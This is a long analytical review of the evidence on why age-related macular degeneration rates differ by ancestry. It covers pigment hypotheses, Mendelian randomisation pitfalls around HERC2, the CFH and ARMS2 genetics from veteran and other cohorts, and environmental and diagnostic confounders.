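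Part of the eight-year delay could come from the way the groups are formed. The patients started L-DOPA at an average age of 67 or 68. Suppose the drug does nothing and doctors diagnose equal numbers of AMD cases at ages 60, 70 and 80, for an average of 70. If everyone in the L-DOPA group starts treatment at 68, and the group includes only AMD diagnosed afterwards, its cases occur at 70 and 80, for an average of 75. Excluding the early cases would then create an apparent delay of five years. A fairer comparison would follow treated and untreated people who were the same age and free of AMD when treatment began.

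Figueroa and McKay also report that people taking L-DOPA were less likely ever to receive an AMD diagnosis. But people with Parkinson's disease are less likely to have smoked than others of their age, and smoking raises the risk of AMD. They may also find it harder to get to an eye examination. A randomised trial would avoid these problems. Figueroa and McKay list four clinical studies designed to follow up the findings from records, none of which had published results when they wrote in 2020. Even a successful trial would not show that darker eyes naturally produce enough L-DOPA to protect against AMD.

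### The missing evidence from albinism

If melanin protects against AMD, people with albinism, who lack it, should develop the disease more often. Doncheva and colleagues know of no report that they do, but add that doctors could easily have missed a higher rate because albinism is rare and people with it have poor vision from childhood. Gradual loss of central vision is harder to notice in someone whose central vision was already weak, and an underdeveloped fovea may make the macula harder to assess.

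Albinism is so rare that no individual doctor would see enough cases to notice even a large effect on AMD risk. If one person in 20,000 has albinism, a million people aged 75 to 84 will include 50 who have it. At the rate of AMD among white people of that age in MESA, about 8 of the 50 would have AMD. Doubling the risk would raise that to about 16, spread across a whole country's clinics.

Figueroa and McKay remark that clinicians have rarely identified a patient with both albinism and AMD, and they ask whether albinism might even be protective. That would count against their own hypothesis, since people without tyrosinase cannot make melanin, or L-DOPA by the usual route. Data from a national register of albinism could help show whether melanin or L-DOPA signalling protects against AMD, because people with a faulty *GPR143* have pigment but no working L-DOPA receptor. If melanin itself protects,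 AMD should be unusually common in people without tyrosinase and much less so in people without the receptor, but if the signalling protects, AMD should be common in both groups.

### Eye colour within one broad ancestry group

Comparisons between Black and white populations cannot separate the effect of pigment from that of their other differences. Europeans offer a better test because their eye colour varies widely while their ancestry varies less. If melanin protects against AMD, blue-eyed Europeans should develop it more often than brown-eyed ones.

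Studies have not consistently found that melanin protects against AMD. Connell and colleagues describe many conflicting results and identify iris colour only as a possible risk factor. Seventeen years later, Reinisalo and colleagues say only that lighter eyes and hair may be associated with different forms of AMD. The same kinds of study link smoking to AMD much more clearly, so any effect of eye colour within European populations is probably small.

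Iris colour is also an imperfect measure of the relevant pigment. Dark-eyed people tend to have more melanin in the choroid, but iris colour does not indicate how much is in the RPE. Ancestry can still confound the comparison, because blue eyes are more common in northern than in southern Europe and other genes also vary from north to south. Sorting people into blue, green and brown discards much of the variation in eye colour, and studies of late AMD often have few cases.

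A direct measure of fundus colour avoids some of these problems. In *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025) used UK Biobank photographs to compute a retinal pigment score (RPS), a continuous measure of background pigmentation. They tested whether the score was associated with any of 308 diseases in 37,067 participants of European ancestry. After correction for the number of tests, four associations remained, none of them with AMD. People with darker fundi had less actinic keratosis (a sun-related skin lesion), less non-melanoma skin cancer and less migraine, but more chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

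This result limits the plausible size of an effect but does not exclude one. In a larger genetic analysis, about 2 per cent of UK Biobank participants developed AMD. The same rate here would give roughly 740 cases. With that many cases, each standard deviation of extra pigment would have to lower the odds of AMD by about 13 per cent to have an even chance of passing the strict threshold. A 5 per cent reduction would probably go undetected. Melanoma, which has a well-known link to fair skin, also fell short of the threshold, with 643 cases.

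### The pigment genes *MC1R* and *DCT*

Researchers can also compare people within a population by their genes, which do not change when an eye becomes diseased. Reinisalo and colleagues examined 26 variants in six pigment genes in Finnish patients with wet AMD and in people without the disease. Two variants were associated with the disease, one in *DCT*, which encodes an enzyme needed for eumelanin, and one near *MC1R*, the receptor gene best known for its role in red hair.

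People with two copies of the *DCT* variant had 3.3 times the odds of wet AMD (confidence interval 1.04 to 10.2). For two copies of the *MC1R* variant, the odds ratio was 1.7 (1.004 to 2.9), but the association was no longer significant after adjustment for age and sex. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of variants tested. Without that correction, 26 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 1.3 positive results on average by chance alone.

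Reinisalo and colleagues then tested the two variants again in British, Hungarian and Polish samples, bringing the total to 775 patients and 959 controls. The *DCT* association did not appear in any of the three. The *MC1R* variant showed no association in the British or Hungarian samples, and in the Polish sample it was associated with lower odds of wet AMD (odds ratio 0.67). Reinisalo and colleagues suggest that the Finns' unusual genetic history could explain the disagreement. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since the Finnish and Polish results both only just reached significance.

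Reinisalo and colleagues also tested whether the *MC1R* variant affects the gene's activity in RPE cells. They attached the DNA that switches the gene on to a gene for a light-producing enzyme and measured how brightly the cells glowed. The variant reduced activity to 82 per cent of normal in one cell line and 90 per cent in another. A neighbouring variant cut it to 59 and 47 per cent, but genotyping checks found no variation at that site, so it could not have produced the associations with AMD.

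No one measured melanin in the participants' eyes, and an earlier study had found no link between the *MC1R* variant and iris colour. *MC1R* also helps control inflammation, so even a solid association with AMD might not involve pigment. The paper's conclusion that the two variants increase the risk of wet AMD in Finns is stronger than these results support.

### A variant near *OCA2* and *HERC2*

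A much larger study has since linked AMD to the best-known gene region for eye colour. *Deciphering gene–smoking interactions in age-related macular degeneration through cross-biobank genomic integration* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined four genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which search the genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease. The four studies covered 42,542 people with AMD and 920,322 without it, all from European cohorts. The analysis confirmed 41 known regions and identified two new ones. One of the new regions was marked by rs12913832, a variant in *HERC2* that controls the activity of the neighbouring gene *OCA2*, which is needed for melanin production.

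Each person inherits two copies of this stretch of DNA, each with either an A or a G at this position. Rajesh and colleagues found that each A raised the retinal pigment score by 0.44 standard deviations in people of European ancestry. The A allele is also associated with brown eyes, while the G allele reduces the activity of *OCA2* and is associated with blue eyes.

The association would support the protective account if G raised the risk of AMD, and count against it if A did. Guo and colleagues discuss the role of *OCA2* in eye colour but do not say which allele is associated with more AMD, or how large the effect is. Reinisalo and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Gorman and colleagues that also linked this region to AMD, but do not give the direction of the effect. The link is statistically convincing, but it is not evidence that melanin protects against AMD until the direction is clear.

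Even the direction would not settle the cause, because several explanations could produce a link between this variant and diagnosed AMD.

| Possible explanation | Allele that would go with more diagnosed AMD |
|---|---|
| Melanin, or L-DOPA from making it, protects the macula | G (lighter) |
| Ageing melanin harms the macula | A (darker) |
| Drusen are easier to see against a dark fundus | A (darker) |
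| Signs of AMD are harder to see against a dark fundus | G (lighter) |
| The variant affects the eye in some way unrelated to pigment | Either |
| Ancestry within Europe differs between cases and controls | Either |

Both visibility explanations are possible because a GWAS compares people with and without a diagnosis. An international AMD consortium supplied 16,144 of the cases in Guo and colleagues' analysis. The other 26,000 or so came from biobanks and health-system cohorts, which depend largely on diagnoses in medical records. If fundus colour affects how readily a doctor notices drusen, a gene for fundus colour will appear to be a gene for AMD. Rajesh and colleagues cite a suggestion that drusen stand out more against a dark fundus. They also cite an AMD classifier that gave more false positives in carriers of the less common allele, which is A in Europeans.

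Apart from pigmentation, *HERC2* variants are associated with refractive error (long- or short-sightedness). Long-sightedness is a suspected risk factor for AMD. People who need glasses also have their eyes examined more often, so opticians have more chances to spot early disease.

Even if G raises the risk, the variant probably accounts for little of the difference between populations. Its frequency is 78 per cent among Europeans in UK Biobank, or 1.56 copies per person, and about 4 per cent in the Asian cohorts of a recent glaucoma study, or 0.08 copies per person. If each copy raised the odds of AMD by 10 per cent, a plausible effect for a newly discovered variant, the difference of about 1.5 copies would raise the odds in Europeans by 15 per cent. By comparison, the odds of early AMD in MESA were more than twice as high in white as in Black participants. Other pigment variants could add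 to the total, but each would need a similar effect on AMD.

### Mendelian randomisation and a dominant variant

Mendelian randomisation uses inherited variants as natural experiments. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random. Among people of similar ancestry, those who inherit alleles for darker eyes should therefore resemble everyone else in diet, income and smoking. If they develop AMD less often, pigment is a likely reason.

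The argument depends on three assumptions, which Julian, Cooper-Knock and colleagues (2023) set out in *Phenome-wide Mendelian randomisation analysis identifies causal factors for age-related macular degeneration*. The variants must be associated with the trait (here, pigment), must not be associated with confounders, and must affect the disease only through the trait.

Pigment variants are clearly associated with pigment, as the method requires. Their independence from confounders is harder to establish because pigment alleles vary with ancestry even within Europe, although researchers can adjust for much of this. The last assumption, that the variants affect AMD only through pigment, is the most problematic, and data on AMD alone cannot prove it. Pleiotropy, in which one variant has several effects, can violate it, as when a variant changes both pigment and the shape of the eye.

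Each variant gives its own estimate of the causal effect:

```
effect of pigment on AMD = (variant's effect on AMD) / (variant's effect on pigment)
```

Researchers then average the variants' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A common variant that strongly affects pigment therefore counts for far more than a weak or rare one. If one variant dominates the average and also affects the disease other than through pigment, the method gives the wrong answer.

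This appears to have happened in a study of primary angle-closure glaucoma, a disease in which the iris blocks the eye's drainage channel and rising pressure damages the optic nerve. In *GWAS for primary angle-closure glaucoma identifies loci related to ocular biometry*, Luben, Biradar and colleagues (2025) combined seven European cohorts that included 3,183 cases. Each copy of the A allele of rs12913832 was associated with 31 per cent higher odds of the disease. Mendelian randomisation using a set of eye-colour variants suggested that darker eyes cause angle-closure glaucoma.

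Luben and colleagues then repeated the calculation, leaving out one variant at a time, and found that the apparent effect depended on a single variant at *HERC2*. If eye colour were the cause, other variants that darken the eye should have raised the risk in the same way, but they did not. Luben and colleagues conclude that the *HERC2* region probably affects risk in another way, perhaps through refractive error. Eye colour may also be a proxy for iris thickness, and a thick iris can narrow the drainage channel. In the Asian cohorts, the A allele was associated with slightly lower odds of the disease, which is another reason to doubt a simple effect of dark eyes.

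The same variant, rs12913832 in *HERC2*, would dominate a similar study of AMD. Rajesh and colleagues found 20 variants associated with the retinal pigment score and published the strength and frequency of each. Under the usual weighting, rs12913832 would account for about 60 per cent of the average. Suppose that it raised the odds of AMD through refractive error, giving an estimate of 22 per cent higher odds per standard deviation of pigment, and that the other 19 variants had no effect. The combined estimate would still be about 13 per cent higher odds, even though pigment had no effect on AMD. Leaving out rs12913832 would reveal the mistake, but it would also remove more than half of the information.

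Two studies came close to running this test. Rajesh and colleagues used Mendelian randomisation with their pigment score, but they tested skin cancers, actinic keratosis, migraine and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, not AMD. They found evidence that the genes for a darker fundus protect against the skin conditions. Pigment in the retina cannot protect the skin, so the obvious explanation is pleiotropy, because the same genes also darken the skin.

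Julian and colleagues tested 4,591 traits against early AMD in 14,034 cases and 91,214 controls. Of the 44 traits that passed their criteria, most were measures of fats in the blood and none was a pigment trait. This is weak evidence against an effect of pigment, because the number of cigarettes smoked per day also failed to pass, and they warn against reading their negative results as proof of no effect. They had also excluded a large batch of traits from UK Biobank, a major source of genetic data on hair and skin colour, because some of their AMD data came from the same people.

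A useful study of AMD would use many pigment variants and report the result with and without the *HERC2* region. It would also use cases that graders identified from both OCT scans and colour photographs, since the scans show drusen as bumps beneath the RPE and depend less on background colour.

### Fundus pigment and AMD across populations

If pigment explained why AMD risk differs between populations, groups with darker fundi should have less AMD. The pigment figures below come from UK Biobank and the AMD figures from MESA, so they describe different people in different countries.

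| Group | Retinal pigment score, compared with white participants | Any AMD in MESA |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 (reference) | 5.4% |
| Black | 1.15 standard deviations darker | 2.4% |
| Chinese | 1.49 standard deviations darker | 4.6% |

Chinese participants had the darkest fundi but nearly as much AMD as white participants. Their ranking above Black participants may be misleading, because Rajesh and colleagues adjusted the fundus pigment figures for skin and hair colour. Since darker skin goes with a darker fundus, this adjustment removes some of the extra pigment from Black participants' figures.

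Rajesh and colleagues also give unadjusted scores for photographs from other countries. The median was 40 in a Tanzanian sample, 30 in a Chinese one and 28 in an Indigenous Australian one, compared with about −1 in UK Biobank, where 92 per cent of participants were white. The cameras differed, and everyone in the Tanzanian and Australian samples had diabetes. The Tanzanian sample was the darkest by this measure. The Chinese median was about three-quarters of the way from the UK Biobank median to the Tanzanian one. In MESA, however, the rate of any AMD among Chinese participants was only about a quarter of the way from the white rate to the Black rate.

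Misdiagnosed wet AMD in the Chinese group does not fully explain this. When only early AMD is counted, the Chinese rate is a little under halfway from the white rate to the Black rate, but for new cases of early AMD over the following eight years, it is only about a fifth of the way. A levelling-off of protection once an eye has a certain amount of pigment would not explain it either, because the two darker groups should then have similar rates.

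Wong and colleagues' worldwide estimates fit the pigment account better, since AMD of any stage was about equally common in Asian and African populations and more common in European ones. But the Asian estimate combines surveys whose rates differ as widely as those from Beijing and Hisayama. Differences in age and method explain some of the variation, and no one has shown that fundus pigment explains the rest.

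Pigment also varies widely within each group. In UK Biobank, every ethnic group had members in every fifth of the pigment range, except that no Chinese participants were in the lightest fifth. A survey that measured fundus pigment and graded AMD in the same people could show whether those with more pigment have less AMD within each group, and how much of the gap between groups remains among people with equal pigment. Given the current figures, something besides pigment must be raising the rate in Chinese participants or lowering it in Black participants.

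## Inherited differences other than pigment

Genes unrelated to pigment could plausibly explain the rest of the difference in AMD rates. *HTRA1-AS1, an ARMS2-region long non-coding RNA, is downregulated in retinas* (2025) puts the genetic share of the risk at up to 70 per cent. But such estimates describe differences within a population, and they do not show how much of a gap between populations is genetic. Height, for example, is strongly inherited in both North and South Korea, yet the difference in average height between the two countries comes mostly from nutrition.

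### The two main risk regions

The complement system is a set of blood proteins that mark microbes and dead cells for destruction. One branch is always slightly active, so the body's own tissues need protection from it. Factor H, encoded by the gene *CFH*, switches complement off on those tissues, including Bruch's membrane.

A common variant called Y402H changes one amino acid in factor H. According to *Molecular Crosstalk in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2026), the altered protein attaches less well to Bruch's membrane and the RPE, so complement stays too active there and causes chronic inflammation. The review reports a two- to fourfold increase in risk, depending on whether a person has one or two copies.

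Y402H may not itself cause the increased risk. Sivakumaran, Igo and colleagues (2011), in *A 32 kb Critical Region Excluding Y402H in CFH Mediates Risk*, traced the risk to a nearby stretch of DNA that does not contain it. If so, Y402H is a marker that people tend to inherit along with the causal variant, and how often the two are inherited together can vary between populations.

*CFH* affects both late forms of the disease. In Icelandic patients, *CFH Y402H Confers Similar Risk of Soft Drusen* reports odds ratios of 2.32 for wet AMD and 2.27 for geographic atrophy. Because these ratios are so similar, the *CFH* region alone cannot explain why the gap between Black and white populations is clearer for geographic atrophy than for wet AMD.

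The other main region, on chromosome 10, contains the neighbouring genes *ARMS2* and *HTRA1*. People usually inherit the risk variants in the two genes together, so geneticists have struggled to tell which gene causes the harm. The usual marker is the *ARMS2* variant A69S. The 2025 paper on *HTRA1-AS1* adds another candidate, an RNA from the same region that is scarcer in retinas with AMD, although the disease could instead be causing the shortage.

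*Genetic risk factors for late age-related macular degeneration in India* (Rajendran, Dhoble and colleagues, 2017) reports that each risk allele usually multiplies the odds of late AMD by about 2.5 for *CFH* and 3 for *ARMS2/HTRA1*. If the effects multiply, someone with two risk alleles in each region has about 56 times the odds of someone with none. The effects on early disease can be much weaker. In India, each *ARMS2* risk allele multiplied the odds of wet AMD by 2.9 but the odds of early AMD by only 1.2, and Y402H had no detectable link with early AMD.

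### The multi-ancestry study of American veterans

Until recently, large genetic studies of AMD covered only people of European or Asian ancestry. *Genome-wide association analyses identify distinct genetic architectures for age-related macular degeneration* (Gorman, Voloudakis and colleagues, *Nature Genetics*, 2024) reported the first GWAS of AMD in people of African and Hispanic ancestry. Its main source was the Million Veteran Program, a genetic study of people who use the US veterans' health service. The researchers combined this with five other cohorts: an international AMD consortium, a Californian health-plan cohort, UK Biobank and two sets of clinical-trial patients.

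| Ancestry group | Cases | Controls | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 57,290 | 324,430 | All six |
| African | 2,302 | 29,223 | Veterans only |
| Hispanic/Latino | 1,656 | 10,819 | Veterans only |

The study had no Asian-ancestry group, and 91 per cent of the veterans in the programme were men. The researchers assigned veterans to groups by combining self-reported race and ethnicity with genetic data. Cases were veterans with AMD recorded on at least two eye clinic visits, and controls were those with at least two such visits and no diagnosis. The visit requirement excluded unexamined people from the control group. The case definition did not separate early from late disease.

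The study found 63 regions associated with AMD, 30 of them new. The European analysis alone found 60, including 27 of the new ones, and combining the three groups added three more. Some of the new regions contain genes involved in complement, fat metabolism and blood vessels, and three are pigment regions, including *HERC2/OCA2*.

In the African-ancestry analysis, only one region met the significance threshold and was replicated in another ancestry group. It lies among the HLA genes, not at *CFH* or *ARMS2/HTRA1*. HLA proteins display fragments of microbes and other material to immune cells. The researchers traced the signal to three HLA alleles that people inherit as a block. Each copy of the block multiplied the odds of AMD by 1.51 (confidence interval 1.37 to 1.66) in African-ancestry veterans and by 1.16 in European-ancestry veterans. The same block is associated with coeliac disease,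 and earlier laboratory work found that antibodies against one HLA protein bind to drusen, which makes a role in AMD plausible.

The risk variants at *CFH* and *ARMS2/HTRA1* were about equally common in African-ancestry and European-ancestry veterans, but their effects were much smaller in African-ancestry veterans. An increase of one standard deviation in a genetic score built from earlier European data multiplied the odds of AMD by 1.76 in European-ancestry, 1.47 in Hispanic and only 1.13 in African-ancestry veterans. Part of that drop is technical, because the score relies on markers, and a marker that is usually inherited with the harmful variant in Europeans may not be in other populations.

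### Local ancestry at *CFH*

Genetic effects could look weak in African-ancestry veterans because doctors diagnosed AMD less accurately in Black patients or because those patients had mostly early cases. Either would make every genetic effect look smaller. Local-ancestry analysis avoids this problem by comparing stretches of DNA within the same group of people.

Most African Americans have some European ancestors. DNA passes down in long stretches that break and rejoin in each generation, so their chromosomes are a patchwork of African and European segments. To trace these segments, software first identifies which variants lie together on each of a person's two copies of a chromosome; the set on one copy is called a haplotype. It then compares each segment with reference samples, in this case from 108 West Africans and 99 people of European descent, and assigns it to the population it matches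 best. On average, the African-ancestry veterans' DNA was 81 per cent African and 19 per cent European.

Gorman and colleagues then estimated the effect of the Y402H risk allele separately for each kind of haplotype.

| Group | Y402H risk alleles counted | Odds ratio per allele (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| African-ancestry veterans | All | 1.13 (1.06–1.20) |
| African-ancestry veterans | On African haplotypes | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) |
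| African-ancestry veterans | On European haplotypes | 1.40 (1.23–1.60) |
| Hispanic veterans | All | 1.49 (1.37–1.63) |
| Hispanic veterans | On African haplotypes | 1.04 (0.78–1.39) |

The difference between 1.07 and 1.40 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Diagnostic bias is also an unlikely cause, because doctors don't know which ancestor a patient's copy of *CFH* was inherited from. The people compared share a racial category and a health service, so the cause is probably in the DNA around Y402H.

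One candidate is a nearby deletion that removes two related genes, *CFHR3* and *CFHR1*, and protects against AMD. It occurs on about 40 per cent of African haplotypes and 20 per cent of European ones. But Gorman and colleagues found that African haplotypes with the deletion mostly lack the Y402H risk allele. The deletion therefore protects the comparison group, which should make the risk allele look more harmful in African haplotypes. It could still lower average risk in African populations because it is common. The weaker effect of Y402H fits better with the idea that Y402H is only a marker, which African haplotypes often carry without the harmful variant.

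The same data allow a rough estimate of how much *CFH* contributes to the gap in diagnosed AMD. Among African-ancestry veterans, each European haplotype at *CFH* was associated with 12 per cent higher odds of AMD, so two would raise the odds by about 25 per cent. African-ancestry veterans were 57 per cent less likely than European-ancestry veterans to receive an AMD diagnosis over time, which makes the European rate about 2.3 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that multiply, *CFH* would account for about a quarter of that gap. Even this may be an overestimate, because people with a European haplotype at *CFH* tend to have more European DNA elsewhere too. The 12 per cent figure comes from a simple count of haplotypes, which does not separate the effect of *CFH* from that of the other DNA.

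Publicity for the study went further than the results. The subtitle of Cleveland Clinic's *Study Is First to Reveal That Genes Causing AMD Vary by Ancestry* states that *CFH* triggers the disease in white patients but not in Black patients. But many Black patients have a European haplotype at *CFH*, and they do have the added risk. Neal Peachey, a co-author of the study, told mivision in *AMD Genetics Vary by Ancestry* (2025) that drugs aimed at complement are unlikely to work in people for whom the pathway is not a genetic risk factor. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a drug can help by blocking a process even if common variants do not explain who develops the disease. Only trials with enough Black participants could settle the question. It matters in practice because both drugs that US regulators approved for geographic atrophy in 2023 block complement proteins.

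### The dispute over *ARMS2* and the limits of small samples

The results for *ARMS2* are harder to interpret. In African-ancestry veterans, the A69S risk allele had almost no effect on risk, whether it was on an African or a European haplotype. In Hispanic veterans, it clearly affected risk on haplotypes of every origin. The allele's effect therefore seems not to depend on the origin of its haplotype, but something else about African-ancestry veterans appears to cancel it.

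Gorman and colleagues propose that *ARMS2* raises risk mainly in people who also have risk from *CFH*. Among African-ancestry veterans, they found the usual *ARMS2* effect in those with two European haplotypes at *CFH* and almost none in those with two African haplotypes. In European-ancestry veterans, the two risk alleles together raised the odds by 11 per cent more than their separate effects would predict. The proposal is attractive, but the subgroup with two European haplotypes is small. If 19 per cent of haplotypes are European, only about 4 per cent of people should have two at *CFH*, or roughly 80 of the 2,302 cases.

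A study with better diagnoses reached a different conclusion about *ARMS2/HTRA1*. In *Diverse ancestry GWAS for advanced age-related macular degeneration*, Gorski, Grunin and colleagues (2024) compared 16,108 patients with late AMD and 18,038 people without AMD, all confirmed by eye specialists. They found that *ARMS2/HTRA1* at least doubled the odds of late AMD in every ancestry group, including the African one. They agreed that *CFH* has little or no effect in people of African ancestry, with an odds ratio of 1.23 (0.79 to 1.90) for the leading variant.

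The African-ancestry sample contained only 50 cases. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, it gave nearly a 90 per cent chance of detecting a variant that doubles the odds, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.4. The sample was large enough to show that *CFH* lacks its full European effect in people of African ancestry, but too small to rule out a smaller effect.

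The studies may disagree because they included different forms of AMD. In India, *ARMS2* had a large effect on wet AMD and a small one on early AMD. If the Black veterans mostly had drusen or early disease, *ARMS2* would appear to have a weak effect in them even if it worked normally. *Dissecting the biological complexity of age-related macular degeneration* (2025) notes that studies often combine different forms of AMD to increase sample size, which obscures which gene affects which form. Different forms of AMD could not explain the *CFH* result, however, because the African and European haplotypes came from the same patients.

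The veterans' study could miss variants with small effects. A GWAS tests millions of variants, so its significance threshold is strict, and with 2,302 cases a common variant needs an odds ratio of about 1.2 to have an even chance of passing. Many variants found in large European studies have smaller effects than that, so their absence from the African-ancestry results is not evidence that they have no effect in Black patients. The weak result for Y402H is more informative, because the study would easily have detected an effect as large as the one seen in Europeans.

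Newer studies have mostly identified more genes rather than shown how their effects differ between populations. *Integrative genomic and proteomic analyses identify candidate genetic loci* (2026) combined four studies with 28,543 cases and found 25 genetic regions, seven of which are new candidates. In *Genetic determinants of age-related macular degeneration in Middle Eastern populations*, Sannan (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that these populations remain understudied.

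### Rarer alleles and weaker alleles

Ancestry can affect how common a risk allele is and how strongly it raises risk, and Y402H shows both patterns. *An update on the genetics of age-related macular degeneration* gives its frequency as 34 per cent in Caucasian, 35 per cent in African-American, 17 per cent in Hispanic and 7 per cent in Japanese people. The allele is common in people of African ancestry but has a weak effect, while in Hispanic people it is rarer but seems to have its full effect. Among the Hispanic veterans, 38 per cent of European haplotypes and 3 per cent of Native American ones carried it, but its effect was large on both backgrounds. *Susceptibility to advanced age-related macular degeneration and alleles of complement factor H* (2012), a small Mexican study, reports an odds ratio of 3.8.

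The effect of a rare allele is difficult to measure. *Association of CFH, LOC387715, and HTRA1 polymorphisms with exudative age-related macular degeneration* lists three Chinese studies in which between 2.8 and 8 per cent of gene copies in people without AMD carried the Y402H risk allele. The frequencies in patients and controls imply odds ratios of about 1.3, 1.5 and 4.4. A spread this wide is expected from small studies of a rare allele.

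A simple formula shows how much a difference in frequency matters. Let *p* be the frequency of the risk allele and OR the odds ratio per copy. Compared with people who have no risk allele, the average relative odds in the population are:

```
average relative odds = (1 - p + p × OR)²
```

The expression in brackets is the average effect of one gene copy, and squaring it accounts for the two copies everyone inherits. Rajendran and colleagues give approximate frequencies for Europeans and East Asians.

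| Region | OR | *p*, European | *p*, East Asian | Average, European | Average, East Asian | European ÷ East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CFH* | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.05–0.10 | 2.10 | 1.16–1.32 | 1.59–1.82 |
| *ARMS2* | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.96 | 3.24 | 0.60 |
| Both | | | | 4.12 | 3.74–4.28 | 0.96–1.10 |

*CFH* alone would give Europeans 59 to 82 per cent higher average odds of late AMD than East Asians, while *ARMS2* alone would give them 40 per cent lower odds. Together, these two largest known genetic effects predict almost no difference, with a ratio of European to East Asian odds between 0.96 and 1.10. Considering only *CFH* would therefore make genes seem to explain a lower rate of AMD in East Asians.

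The calculation assumes that each risk allele multiplies the odds by the same amount in both populations, that the two regions act independently, and that people choose partners without regard to these genes. It also assumes that Europeans and East Asians with no risk alleles have equal odds, and it leaves out every other AMD gene. Some of these assumptions are doubtful. For example, Gorman and colleagues found an interaction between *CFH* and *ARMS2*, which contradicts the assumption that the two regions act independently.

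In India, both alleles have a frequency of about 0.32. With the same odds ratios, the formula predicts that Indians have about 43 per cent higher odds of late AMD than Europeans. With the odds ratios that Rajendran and colleagues measured in India (1.99 and 2.94), the predicted excess falls to 11 per cent. A modest error in an odds ratio can therefore change the prediction as much as a real difference between populations can.

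Gene frequencies can also make an explanation of low AMD rates look better supported than it is. Morrison, Magalhaes and colleagues found AMD in only 2 of 535 people in Timor-Leste and suggested that protective *CFH* variants might be responsible (*Ancestry of the Timorese*, 2015). The *CFH* risk allele Y402H was rare there, at about 7 per cent, but the *HTRA1* risk allele was unusually common. The participants' average age was also only 55, which would keep AMD rare in any population.

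### Smoking, diet and other exposures

Groups with different ancestry often differ in smoking, diet, income and where they live. Smoking is the best-established avoidable cause of AMD, but differences in smoking could produce only a modest gap between groups. If smoking doubles the risk, a population in which 30 per cent smoke would have 18 per cent more AMD than one in which 10 per cent smoke. Even if everyone smoked in one population and nobody in the other, the rate would only double, which is less than the 2.3-fold gap among veterans.

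Among European-ancestry male veterans aged 75 to 85, about 35 per cent of those in the top tenth of genetic risk had AMD, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of those in the bottom tenth. Smoking and heavy drinking made less difference. Smoking could still raise the risk more in people with certain genes. Guo and colleagues looked for such interactions only in European cohorts, so we cannot tell from their study whether smoking is equally harmful in other populations.

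Diet is harder to assess because Fisher and colleagues did not list it among the factors they adjusted for in MESA, and a lifelong difference in lutein and zeaxanthin intake could plausibly affect the macula. Unmeasured exposures can also hide part of a gap. If Black participants had more of some harmful exposure than white participants, equalising it would widen the difference in AMD.

Unequal access to care also affects the size of the gap. Gorman and colleagues cite a study of Medicare patients in which Black people were 74 per cent less likely than white people to be diagnosed with AMD. The figure among veterans, who use a single health service, was 57 per cent. That is closer to the result from the MESA photographs, in which Black participants had 55 per cent lower odds of early AMD. Better access to eye examinations may explain the smaller gap among veterans, although the studies also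 differed in method and in their participants' age and sex.

### Why mediation by race needs careful wording

Gorman and colleagues write that lower AMD prevalence in people of African ancestry is "at least partly mediated by reduced risk at *CFH*". They did not run the mediation analysis this wording suggests, which would separate the part of the ancestry effect that passes through *CFH* from the part that does not. Their local-ancestry results support a narrower claim, that *CFH* risk alleles have a weaker effect on African haplotypes.

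A mediation analysis has a clear meaning in a clinical trial, where researchers assign a drug at random, measure blood pressure, and estimate how much of the drug's benefit came from lowering it. Researchers can't assign race, so to ask what a Black woman's risk would have been if she were white, they would have to specify whether to change her pigment genes, her other genes, her childhood neighbourhood, or how doctors treat her. Each choice makes it a different question with a different answer.

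Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving race fixed and asking how far the gap would shrink if both groups had the same distribution of a measured trait, such as melanin. This question may still have more than one answer. In the following invented example, 20 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B have dark fundi.

| | Risk with a light fundus | Risk with a dark fundus | Average risk |
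|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6% | 4% | 5.6% |
| Group B | 4% | 3% | 3.1% |

The gap in average risk between the groups is 2.5 percentage points. If group B had group A's mix of pigment, its average risk would rise to 3.8 per cent, and the gap would shrink by 28 per cent. If group A had group B's mix instead, its risk would fall to 4.2 per cent, and the gap would shrink by 56 per cent. The results differ because risk varies more with pigment in group A. A paper that reported only that "pigment mediates 56 per cent of the racial difference" would omit that the figure depends on which group's pigment mix is changed. Both calculations assume that the link between pigment and AMD within each group is causal.

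The Y402H variant of *CFH* is about equally common in people of European and African ancestry, so giving both groups the same frequency would hardly change the gap. However, the variant's effect differs between the two populations. This may be one reason why Fisher and colleagues' adjustment for two gene variants made so little difference in MESA, since the usual adjustment assumes that a variant has the same effect in everyone.

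### Dividing the gap between pigment and the rest

Gorman and colleagues also used Mendelian randomisation to test whether pigment affects AMD risk, which Rajesh and colleagues had not attempted. In people of European ancestry, each step towards darker eyes on a scale from 0 to 6 lowered the odds of AMD by about 5 per cent (odds ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.94 to 0.97). Each of the four steps from blond to black hair lowered the odds by 12 per cent. A standard check found no sign that the genetic variants affected AMD by other routes.

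This is the best evidence so far that melanin protects against AMD, but the methods do not include a repeat analysis without the *HERC2* region, which could dominate the result as it did for glaucoma. Many of the diagnoses came from medical records, so fundus colour may also have affected who was diagnosed.

If the estimates are right, moving from the lightest to the darkest eyes would lower the odds by about 26 per cent. On the logarithmic scale, that is a little over a third of the gap between European- and African-ancestry veterans. The hair-colour estimate implies 40 per cent lower odds from blond to black, or about three-fifths of the gap. Both figures estimate the same pigment effect, so they can't be added together. Neither scale measures pigment in the RPE or choroid, and both estimates extend a result from Europeans to people with much darker eyes.

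A better estimate would need fundus pigment measurements, genotypes and carefully graded AMD from the same people, many of them of mixed ancestry. Because the main pigment genes and *CFH* lie on different chromosomes, one African American may have European DNA at the pigment genes and African DNA at *CFH*, while another with the same overall ancestry has the reverse. Comparing many such people would help separate the effect of pigment from that of *CFH*. Comparing siblings would be better still, since they grow up in the same household and inherit their parents' DNA segments at random. The study would also need histories of smoking, diet and sunlight exposure, and OCT scans so that fundus colour does not affect who counts as a case.

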